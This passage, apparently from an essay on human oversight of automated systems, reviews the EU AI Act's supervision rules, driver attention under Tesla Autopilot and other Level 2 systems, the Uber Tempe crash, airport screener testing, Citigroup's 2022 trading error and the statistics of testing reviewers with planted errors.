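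### How much the Act leaves to the standard

The Act does resolve one part of the dilemma. The Commission's draft leaves little doubt that, apart from the exception for detecting patterns, a system stays high-risk whoever reviews its output, so an agency gains little under the Act from appointing a nominal reviewer. But as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, complying with Articles 14 and 26 does not settle whether a decision is solely automated under the GDPR, so the older incentive to appoint one remains.

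Article 14 is harder to apply to a system so reliable that no supervisor can usefully correct it. On a strict reading, nobody could lawfully sell such a system for a high-risk use, because people could not effectively oversee it, and some of the most accurate systems would be kept off the market. On a lenient reading, the provider need only supply the five abilities, and the caseworker who approves all 300 recommendations would be enough. The article's stated aim, to minimise the risks that other safeguards leave, supports an intermediate reading, under which supervision must make some measurable difference. But the article does not specify how large a difference, or who should measure it.

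Lawmakers have left those questions to the standards bodies, and the 2026 amendment gives them until December 2027 to answer. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and the Court of Justice could eventually overrule both. Until then, a provider that followed a recognised standard would be presumed to comply. If the standard requires evidence that supervisors catch known errors, the software company will have to find out what a person can do in 96 seconds. If it requires only a documented procedure, the company can comply without finding out, and a critic of the system would have to overcome a legal presumption that its supervision is effective.

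## Drivers who must watch a car that steers itself

The AI Act leaves cars to vehicle safety rules, which have an unusually clear supervision requirement. A driver who turns on a system such as Tesla's Autopilot must watch the road the whole time it steers. When the car makes a mistake, she may have only seconds to correct it.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). At Level 1 the car helps with either speed or steering, and at Level 2, also called partial automation, it handles both. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, while a second function keeps the car in its lane. The driver must still monitor everything and take over when the system fails, even if it gives no warning. She may stop watching only at Level 3 and above, where a different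 kind of rule applies.

Adding automatic steering has little proven safety benefit to offset this burden. In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, noted that this kind of cruise control may prevent some crashes. But it reported that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centring.

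### What drivers do over weeks of use

Mackworth's volunteers watched his clock for two hours at most. To learn what happens over weeks, researchers lend volunteers cars fitted with cameras. In the 2020 study, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent ten people a Volvo S90 with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. After a month, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as they had been at the start. They were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The sample was very small, and IIHS had to correct its figures after finding errors in how the researchers had coded the video.

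IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a larger Volvo study, which followed 29 drivers in three groups for four weeks each. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the last two weeks. The third was distracted from the start, for more than 30 per cent of the time it used the system. That group had the newest software, including updated attention reminders, but the researchers had also recruited it differently, choosing people who drove a lot on highways. They could not say whether the software made any difference.

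Drivers also look away for longer. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) cites research in which the average glance lasted 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot than in manual driving, and the share of glances longer than two seconds rose by 425 per cent. The small change in the average therefore obscures a large increase in long glances, which leave a driver the least time to react.

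These comparisons have a weakness because drivers choose when to turn the automation on. If they use it mainly on quiet roads, where they would be more likely to pick up a phone even when driving manually, the automation will look more distracting than it is. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, dealt with this by having volunteers drive manually on one randomly chosen day a week. Thirty commuters each drove one of five Level 2 models in and around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks. The people coding the video covered the automation display with painter's tape so they would not know whether the system was on.

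Drivers showed more fatigue and did more non-driving activities when using automation than when they chose to drive manually. But their fatigue and total non-driving activity were no higher than on days when they had to drive manually. One likely reason for the difference from chosen manual driving is that they switched the automation off in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, when any driver tends to be more alert. Texting increased after the first week, with no sign that it increased faster with automation than without. Some of the increase in distraction found in other studies may therefore come from drivers getting used to a borrowed car and its cameras.

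An experiment in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* points in the same direction. Drivers had a higher mental workload under Level 2 automation than without it, which may mean they paid more attention to the road. It could also mean that supervising an unfamiliar machine is tiring, as overload theories of vigilance would predict.

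Cooper and colleagues also found that, among drivers who received any warnings from the car, the warnings became more frequent as the weeks passed. This change is harder to explain away, since these commuters used the automation no more than before. Most of the cars gave such warnings when they detected too little force on the steering wheel. So the drivers were increasingly failing to do what the car required, even if they were not texting more than they would have in an ordinary car. The evidence suggests that many drivers relax their supervision within weeks, but how much of their distraction the automation causes remains uncertain.

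### Rules that make the car watch the driver

Regulators have mainly responded by requiring the car to monitor the driver who supervises it. UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, sets conditions for Level 2 systems in the EU and other places that apply UN vehicle rules. If the driver's hands have been off the wheel or her eyes off the road for five seconds, the car must prompt her to return them. If she does not respond, the car must intensify its warnings and eventually stop.

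A separate EU rule requires distraction warnings in cars, whether or not they steer themselves. It has applied to new models since July 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked down, for example at a phone, for about three and a half seconds.

US crash records give some indication of how much these limits help. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, examined crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path. For 109 of them, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

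| How long the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of these crashes, a driver who looked away just as the hazard appeared would have been warned after five seconds, before the impact but sometimes only barely. In the other 50, the warning would have come too late. A limit of three and a half seconds would help in some of those cases, but it would also produce more warnings for harmless glances at a mirror or a road sign. The regulator setting the limit faces the same trade-off between hits and false alarms as the caseworker deciding when to overturn a recommendation.

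### Hands, eyes and attention

Whether such warnings restore attention depends partly on what the car measures. The Teslas in a second IIHS and AgeLab study monitored drivers only with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Model 3 for a month and covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

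Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders became 26 per cent more frequent per mile, while warnings that escalated because the driver was slow to respond fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had quickly learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. Video showed that around each warning they looked away from the road more, did more other things and more often had both hands off the wheel. Judged only by its alarms, the system would have seemed to be working better, because drivers answered them sooner.

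IIHS researcher Alexandra Mueller concluded that escalating reminders are very good at changing drivers' behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed to turn that change into more attentive driving. The reminders may still have done some good, because longer lapses carry a higher risk of a crash and having to nudge the wheel at intervals cuts lapses short. Nobody measured whether this benefit outweighed the growing number of lapses.

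Crash investigators also found that drivers with their hands on the wheel were not always paying attention. In many of the crashes that NHTSA had studied by 2022, drivers had their hands on the wheel as Tesla required and still did nothing to avoid the collision, according to Fortune (2022). Where video was available, drivers should have seen the parked emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before hitting them.

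A driver reading a message can satisfy a force sensor by nudging the wheel. A camera pointed at her face is harder to satisfy, but it still has limits. Ford's BlueCruise lets people drive hands-free and uses a camera to check where they are looking. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, considered two BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. MIT AgeLab's *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (2026) notes that both involved distraction, one from the car's own entertainment and information screen and the other from a phone, along with alcohol. We can't tell from these two crashes how many others the cameras prevented.

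A driver can also look at the road without taking in what is there. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, told Fortune (2024) that you can have your eyes on the road and be "a million miles away in your head". In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars had 76 volunteers supervise a self-driving car on a test track. After the car had driven itself reliably for about half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary object. Twenty-one of the volunteers hit the object even though their eyes were on it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

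That result matters for any rule that relies on cameras, because those drivers would have passed a check of both hands and eyes, yet they did not intervene. Cameras can enforce a ban on reading at the wheel, which alone may save lives, but they cannot detect whether a driver who is watching the road thinks watching is all she needs to do.

### The recall of two million Teslas

American regulators did not always expect carmakers to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after a fatal crash in Florida in 2016. It closed the investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend, noting that the system required the driver's "continual and full attention". Requiring a person to supervise the car helped justify leaving it unchanged, much as judges' discretion helped justify the use of COMPAS in *Loomis*.

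NHTSA's second investigation, which began in 2021, reached a different conclusion. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside several hundred because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. In 211 crashes the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, killing 14 people and injuring 49. Where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers had braked less than a second before impact or not at all, even though they had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged.

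The investigators put much of the blame on design. When a driver tried to correct Autopilot's steering, she felt resistance, and if she persisted, the automatic steering switched off. Other makers' systems paused and then resumed, so drivers could steer without losing the assistance. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much. Compared with its competitors, Tesla had weak checks on the driver, yet let her use the system almost anywhere. NHTSA called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do.

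The records cover only crashes, so they don't show how often drivers noticed a mistake in time to prevent one. They also don't yield a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data about crashes in which an airbag or a similar device goes off, and airbags go off in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. NHTSA based its case on the pattern of crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided, not on a finding that Autopilot was more dangerous than manual driving.

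In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall all of its US cars with Autopilot, about two million, and change their software. It conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes five changes.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering without realising that cruise control is still on | An optional setting that switches both off together |
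| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they turn it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated forced shutdowns |
| Drivers overlook the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

The first problem is that a driver can pass any attention check and still fail to supervise the car. In 55 of the crashes NHTSA examined in detail, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving. Most of these cars crashed within five seconds. A driver in that position may be fully alert and still believe that the car is steering itself.

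Four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a review of whether the changes worked. It had counted 20 crashes in cars with the new software. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when the warnings began. The fix for accidental shutdowns was off by default in recalled cars, and a driver could change the setting while driving. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA also questioned why Tesla had released related safety updates outside the recall. It asked Tesla how far the cars with the new software had driven. Without that mileage, the 20 crashes do not show whether the recall failed.

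By 28 January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate is unusually high for a recall, but it only measures installation. The drivers in the IIHS study also complied with almost every reminder.

In March 2026 NHTSA escalated a separate investigation into Tesla's more ambitious Level 2 system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It concerns nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers promptly when fog, glare or dust blinded its cameras. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the case could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Tesla told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. Drivers must watch the road whether or not the car warns them, but a driver who has come to rely on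 warnings is likely to assume all is well when none comes. This is an omission error, and here it happens in conditions that also make it harder for the driver to see.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

A recall concerns whether the manufacturer should have designed the system differently. After a death, courts and prosecutors must also decide whether to blame the person who was supposed to be watching.

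On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was an experimental vehicle, not a Level 2 product, but its operator had the same duty as a Level 2 driver to watch constantly and intervene when the software failed. The NTSB reported in November 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was in control.

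The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Her last look down lasted around five seconds and ended about a second before the impact. UN Regulation 171 later set a five-second limit for warning an inattentive driver, but even a warning within that limit would have come at about the moment she looked up. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone.

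The board also criticised how Uber supervised its operators. The company had cameras inside its cars, but managers rarely checked the footage. It had put two people in each car but removed one some months before the crash, leaving a single operator to watch the road, usually on a route she had driven many times. The NTSB found that Uber had not recognised the risk of automation complacency or done enough to control it. It listed the company's weak safety culture and Arizona's lax oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

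In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. In 2020, however, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The Florida verdict

On 25 April 2019 a man driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla, assigning Tesla 33 per cent. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news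 site 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

In November 2026 Tesla was asking the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car, as Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports. Tesla has pointed out that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The victims' side replies that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026).

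Others have joined the dispute because the result could affect every maker of such systems. Kang's *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026) reports a manufacturers' association's argument that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) reports the response from an association of plaintiffs' lawyers that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products. The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama want the court to cancel the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that limit applied to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, Tesla would owe about $172 million instead of $243 million, even though the jury thought the driver was more at fault.

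### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Her 2019 article develops the idea using the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

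The term implies both that the operator takes the blame and that this is unfair, because the operator could not really have controlled what happened. The Tempe crash fits the first claim well. Only the operator faced criminal charges, although the NTSB had described failures in the software, the company's management and the state's oversight. Htin calls her a "liability sponge" who absolved the automation's design of its failures.

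The second claim fits less well. She had a working brake and steering wheel and, in the board's view, probably enough time to use them. She was also looking at her phone, which her employer prohibited. It is fairer to say that she was at fault and that others at fault escaped prosecution. Her conviction did not fully absolve the company, since the NTSB published a detailed account of its failings. But a public report is a much lighter consequence than a criminal record, and Uber's managers had made the decisions that left her alone and unsupervised.

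The Florida jury divided the blame between the driver and Tesla, and it imposed punitive damages only on Tesla. Tesla argues on appeal that the driver was the sole cause. If the court agrees, the case will fit the pattern Elish describes. Tesla could be right, because sometimes the driver is the sole cause, and this driver had more control than Elish's operators. He could have pulled over before looking for his phone. Still, the verdict shows that the pattern is not inevitable, at least where injured people can sue a wealthy manufacturer and obtain its records.

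### What negligence law can expect of a monitor

A person is negligent if she fails to take reasonable care. Htin argues that this standard goes wrong when the law appoints someone to do a job that people cannot do reliably, since the inevitable lapse then counts as a breach of duty. He frames the argument with a test that American courts associate with Judge Learned Hand. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

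B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a camera to check the driver's gaze adds $50 to the cost of a car, and over the car's life lowers the chance of a $1 million crash by one in 10,000. It then prevents an expected loss of $100, so a manufacturer that leaves it out is negligent.

The driver's burden is harder to calculate. A glance at the road takes almost no effort, but constant attention through an uneventful hour takes a great deal, and after a certain point she may be unable to sustain it however hard she tries. Htin reasons that a person is not negligent for failing to bear a burden that approaches infinity. He would move the duty to the organisations that can reduce the risk more easily. Deployers would have to design the supervisor's job around human limits and train people for the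 system's failures. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they could show that they had followed a recognised safety standard. Both would have to report failures.

An obvious objection is that drivers choose to rely on the system. Nobody has to turn Autopilot on, and a driver who finds it dulls her attention can turn it off. Commuters in Cooper and colleagues' study did so when traffic became demanding, which suggests that drivers can judge when to do the driving themselves. Drivers also differ greatly. In the IIHS study of 14 Tesla drivers, one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out for ignoring its warnings. If supervising the car were equally impossible for everyone, the lockouts should have been spread more evenly.

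This reply is strong against a driver who picks up a phone, because she can avoid that distraction. It is much weaker against a driver who, like those on Volvo's test track, was looking ahead and still expected the car to stop. She made no identifiable choice to neglect her duty. She did choose to use the system, but its manufacturer had invited her to, perhaps with a name that suggested she was not needed.

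The reply is also weaker for people who supervise as a job. The operator in Tempe could have put away her phone, but she could not decide to drive manually all night or bring her colleague back into the car. Her employer controlled those conditions and could have watched the footage.

A driver's free choice does not excuse the manufacturer either, if the manufacturer could foresee it. NHTSA described the misuse of Autopilot as foreseeable, and by 2023 Tesla had years of crash data. The rules the Florida jury applied allowed it to hold both Tesla and the driver who reached for his phone responsible, and to divide the compensation between them.

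Htin's argument therefore needs narrowing before a court could apply it to driving. A court can reasonably blame a driver for a decision she made while still able to make one, such as picking up a phone or turning on the system where its manual told her not to. It has far less reason to blame her for a lapse that began while she was trying to watch. To tell a decision from a lapse, the court needs evidence of what she was doing before the crash. Cabin camera footage can often provide this, but a steering sensor cannot. The footage may also show that she was looking at the road, which would help her defence and direct attention to the car's design.

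## Keeping supervisors alert and testing whether they catch errors

Courts deal with a driver's lapse after someone has been hurt, but some older safety rules try to prevent lapses. They limit how long a person may watch, check that she is awake, or test what she catches. Airports, railways and trading firms have worked under such rules for years, and their experience gives some idea of which rules help.

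### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits how long airport security officers can review X-ray images of bags without a break. Officers who check cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then spend at least ten minutes away from images, though they can do other work in that time, such as searching bags by hand. The same limits apply to hold baggage, and in both cases only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

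The cap did not come from research on baggage screening. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports an airport security expert's belief that it rests on vigilance experiments, in which performance often fell after about 15 minutes. Studies of professional screeners give little support to that exact figure. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), screeners worked through a simulated hour, some with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and some with none. Neither group got worse. The breaks made the work less distressing but did not improve detection.

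Results from working airports are similar, except when screeners are busy. In data from one airport, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute found 94 per cent of test items at first, 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30. Those who worked more slowly showed no decline. In the 2023 study, aviation authorities let 22 screeners at another airport work for up to an hour, while 19 colleagues kept to 20 minutes. Over four months both groups found about 86 per cent of test items. In the long sessions, the share found fell over time only when the workload was high, as it was for about 15 per cent of images. Screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. Buser and colleagues suspect that the screeners were saving effort.

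They suggest that airports could allow screening sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. Their trial offers less support for a full hour, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and the average session lasted 35 minutes. The trial also suggests that limiting time alone is not enough, since a benefits agency could give its caseworkers a break every 20 minutes and cancel out the advantage by sending them files faster. Differences between individual screeners explained over five times as much of the variation in hit rates as time, workload, time of day and date together, so an employer may gain more from finding out who misses threats than from adjusting the roster.

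How supervisors work between breaks also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or to settle borderline cases. The researchers did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors, and a supervisor who looks only for familiar mistakes may miss new ones.

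### Planted threats

EU airports can also test screeners during their ordinary work with *threat image projection*, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag or shows an image of a complete bag that isn't there. The European Commission's rules forbid any hint that a planted image is coming. The system then confirms that the screener spotted the image or shows her what she missed. The system must keep each screener's results for at least 12 months, and the national authority must check that the images are realistic and up to date.

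The regulation similarly requires random tests during working periods to measure how well each sniffer dog detects explosives, and it limits a team's approval to a maximum of 12 months. The AI Act does not require comparable tests of the people who supervise high-risk systems.

Airports usually plant images of threats in the X-rays of 1 to 4 per cent of bags. This measures how well screeners detect threats and gives them feedback. It also makes threats less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, tests how good these measurements are. It compares screeners' results on the planted images, 1.2 million of them shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with almost 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags.

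Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests. Those who did better on planted images also did better on real items, with an improvement of one standard deviation raising the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half. But screeners found a larger share of planted images than of real items, so a score of 90 per cent on planted images does not mean that a screener would find 90 per cent of real bombs. At another airport, screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Scores at the airport in the study rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had just learned to recognise the pictures.

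The 79 per cent is good evidence that people can catch rare threats when an employer organises the whole job around catching them, but it has limits as a model for supervising AI. These screeners searched the images themselves, on machines without automatic explosive detection, so they had no machine verdict to defer to. The study had no comparison airport without planted images, so it does not show how much the planting improved detection. It also gives no false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for good reasons, such as an oversized bottle of water.

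Planting images can also get screeners into the habit of assuming that a bag they flagged is safe once they learn it contains no planted image. For this reason, Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests with real objects.

### Buttons for train drivers

Railways use a cruder check, a vigilance device that stops the train if the driver doesn't press a button or pedal every minute or so. The older dead man's pedal only had to stay down. In January 2003, a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall in New South Wales, and the weight of his legs held the pedal in place until the train derailed on a curve. He and six other people died.

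A device that requires a fresh press would detect a collapse like that, but it is less effective against drowsiness because pressing becomes a habit. Accident investigators have described drivers who kept resetting the device by reflex when they were too sleepy to take in the signals. Such reports don't show how often the device wakes a driver in time, so it may still prevent many accidents. But a driver can press a button without reading a signal, just as a Tesla driver can nudge the steering wheel without seeing a parked fire engine. A planted threat is a better test because the screener can pass it only by doing her job.

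### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their systems in real time. Both the trader in charge and a risk team that does not answer to the trader must do this. Alerts must appear within five seconds, but staff need only respond "in a timely manner". Firms must test whether monitoring staff can reach one another in an emergency, though the monitoring rules do not require them to test whether those staff notice an alert.

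Britain kept these rules after it left the EU. Two of its financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated a trading error at Citigroup's London business on 2 May 2022. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the number of units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked about right to the trader.

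A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the rest without reading them all. The only warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and it said only that the total was unavailable. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which did show the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

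The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it escalated none of the 284 alerts it received about oversized orders. As European share prices fell, the desk's staff called trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. Citigroup had by then sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

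Mackworth's volunteers had too few signals to hold their attention, whereas Citigroup's staff had hundreds of genuine warnings whose number and layout made them easy to dismiss. The trader discovered the mistake by looking at a different system, which showed a large and growing bet against European shares when it should have shown a bet in their favour. Automatic controls did far more than the monitors, blocking or suspending about $418 billion of the orders. A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped all of them. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but its London desk had not.

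In 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors examined 19 controls in the trading business concerned and judged that all of them operated effectively, although four were badly designed. But Citigroup tested its algorithms one system at a time and did not follow an order through the whole chain. It could have switched off the link to the exchanges and sent a planted order of absurd size through every system to see whether anyone would react.

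### Checklists and experiments

A regulator that wanted to test supervision under the AI Act could start with a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether the supervisor has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are inexpensive and any auditor can use them, but the caseworker who approves all 300 recommendations without reading them could still pass every item.

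Adding items would help only up to a point. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, distinguishes a firm's promise of human review from the working arrangements that make review possible and the records that show it took place. An auditor who asks about all three will learn whether the caseworker has enough time and can disagree without penalty. But a record of approval doesn't show what the caseworker considered, and the auditor still won't know what share of errors the caseworker catches.

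In an experiment, supervisors review outputs that include known errors for a set time, and the examiner counts how many errors the supervisors catch and how many correct outputs they overturn. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, an experiment of this kind, about one tester in seven passed. An examiner can also compare two designs, such as a screen that shows the recommendation immediately and one that hides it until the reviewer has formed a view.

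The position paper acknowledges that testing supervisors is difficult. Experiments need people trained in psychology or a similar field, and results from a hospital may not apply to a bank. Nobody has settled whether a firm should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Some outputs also have no agreed right answer to test against, because people define fairness in incompatible ways. Small firms would find these problems hardest to handle. But the paper warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a firm can always justify its choices in hindsight. The draft European standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, which would help if it comes with a pass mark.

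The paper suggests combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This approach would miss the worst cases, because a reviewer who supervises in name only but has good documentation gets a clear result. It would be safer to require an experiment wherever a missed error could do serious harm, then use the checklist to work out why reviewers failed.

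### How much evidence a test needs

Suppose that a rule requires reviewers to catch at least 90 per cent of errors, and an examiner plants *n* errors in a reviewer's files. If her true hit rate is H and each catch is independent of the others, the chance that she catches them all is Hⁿ. For a reviewer whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent and a test with 29 errors, that is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A reviewer who catches at most 90 per cent of errors would therefore catch 29 out of 29 less than 5 per cent of the time. That is why a perfect score on 29 gives 95 per cent confidence that the hit rate is at least 90 per cent. A perfect score on 28 gives slightly less than 95 per cent confidence.

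Good reviewers will often fail this test. Someone who catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29 planted errors. The examiner can allow one miss at the same level of confidence, but must then plant 46 errors.

Without planted errors, the examiner has to wait for the system to make its own. If it is wrong once in a thousand cases, it will take about 29,000 cases to produce 29 errors. Someone must also establish the right answer in every case, since nobody knows in advance which ones the system got wrong. At ten minutes a case, this would take more than 4,800 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. The work increases as the system becomes more accurate, and more accurate systems are also harder to supervise.

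Planting errors solves that problem but makes them more common than in ordinary work, so the test overstates how well the reviewer catches errors. The ideal observer described earlier, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and both kinds of mistake treated as equally bad, shows how large this overstatement could be.

| Share of files with an error | Errors the ideal reviewer catches |
|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary work) | 10% |
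| 3% | 23% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 50% | 84% |

An examiner who planted errors until one file in ten was wrong would report a hit rate more than four times the rate at which supervisors catch errors in claimants' files under normal conditions. Real people adjust less than the ideal observer, as Wolfe's searchers did, so the overstatement would probably be smaller.

An examiner also can't safely use d′ to correct for the difference. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) notes that d′ is not the most valid measure when prevalence varies. Recent studies favour a related measure that allows suspicion scores to vary more for real threats than for harmless bags.

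One way to keep test conditions close to working conditions is to plant so few errors that their overall frequency barely changes. Another is to plant errors permanently, as airports do, so that the two conditions are the same. Any improvement that planting brings then lasts as long as the planting does. If an agency planted errors for two weeks before an inspection and then stopped, it would be certified for a level of performance its staff no longer maintained.

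### Override rates and time stamps

Most organisations already record how often reviewers overrule the system, but reviewers with the same rate can differ greatly in how many errors they catch. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 files, and two reviewers each check all the files and overturn 100 recommendations. One could have caught every error while the other caught none.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, out of 100 | Correct decisions overturned | Override rate |
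|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files carefully | 80 | 20 | 1% |
| Overturns one file in a hundred at random | 1 | 99 | 1% |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two reviewers apart. If an update then cut the system's errors from 100 to 10, the careful reviewer would catch 8 of them and her override rate would drop to about 0.3 per cent. She would seem to have stopped paying attention, while the other reviewer's rate stayed at 1 per cent. A high rate isn't reassuring either, because a reviewer may be overturning correct decisions to look independent or to meet a target.

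Time stamps can prove that a review did not happen. According to the regulators' timeline, Citigroup's trader had at most about 40 seconds to deal with 711 warnings and a further confirmation. That is about 18 warnings a second, which is faster than anyone can read. But how fast is too fast depends on the task. The airport screeners in the 2023 trial took less than four seconds per image and still found about 86 per cent of the planted threats. Before an agency decides which reviews are suspiciously short, it should time some careful reviewers on typical files.

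The pattern of review times can reveal more than the average, because a slow reviewer may still not be checking properly. A caseworker who spends as long on a two-page file as on a forty-page one is probably not reading either properly. If she speeds up through the day, she may be saving effort, as the screeners seemed to do, and her manager could move her to other work before she starts missing more errors.

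### A test for a benefits office

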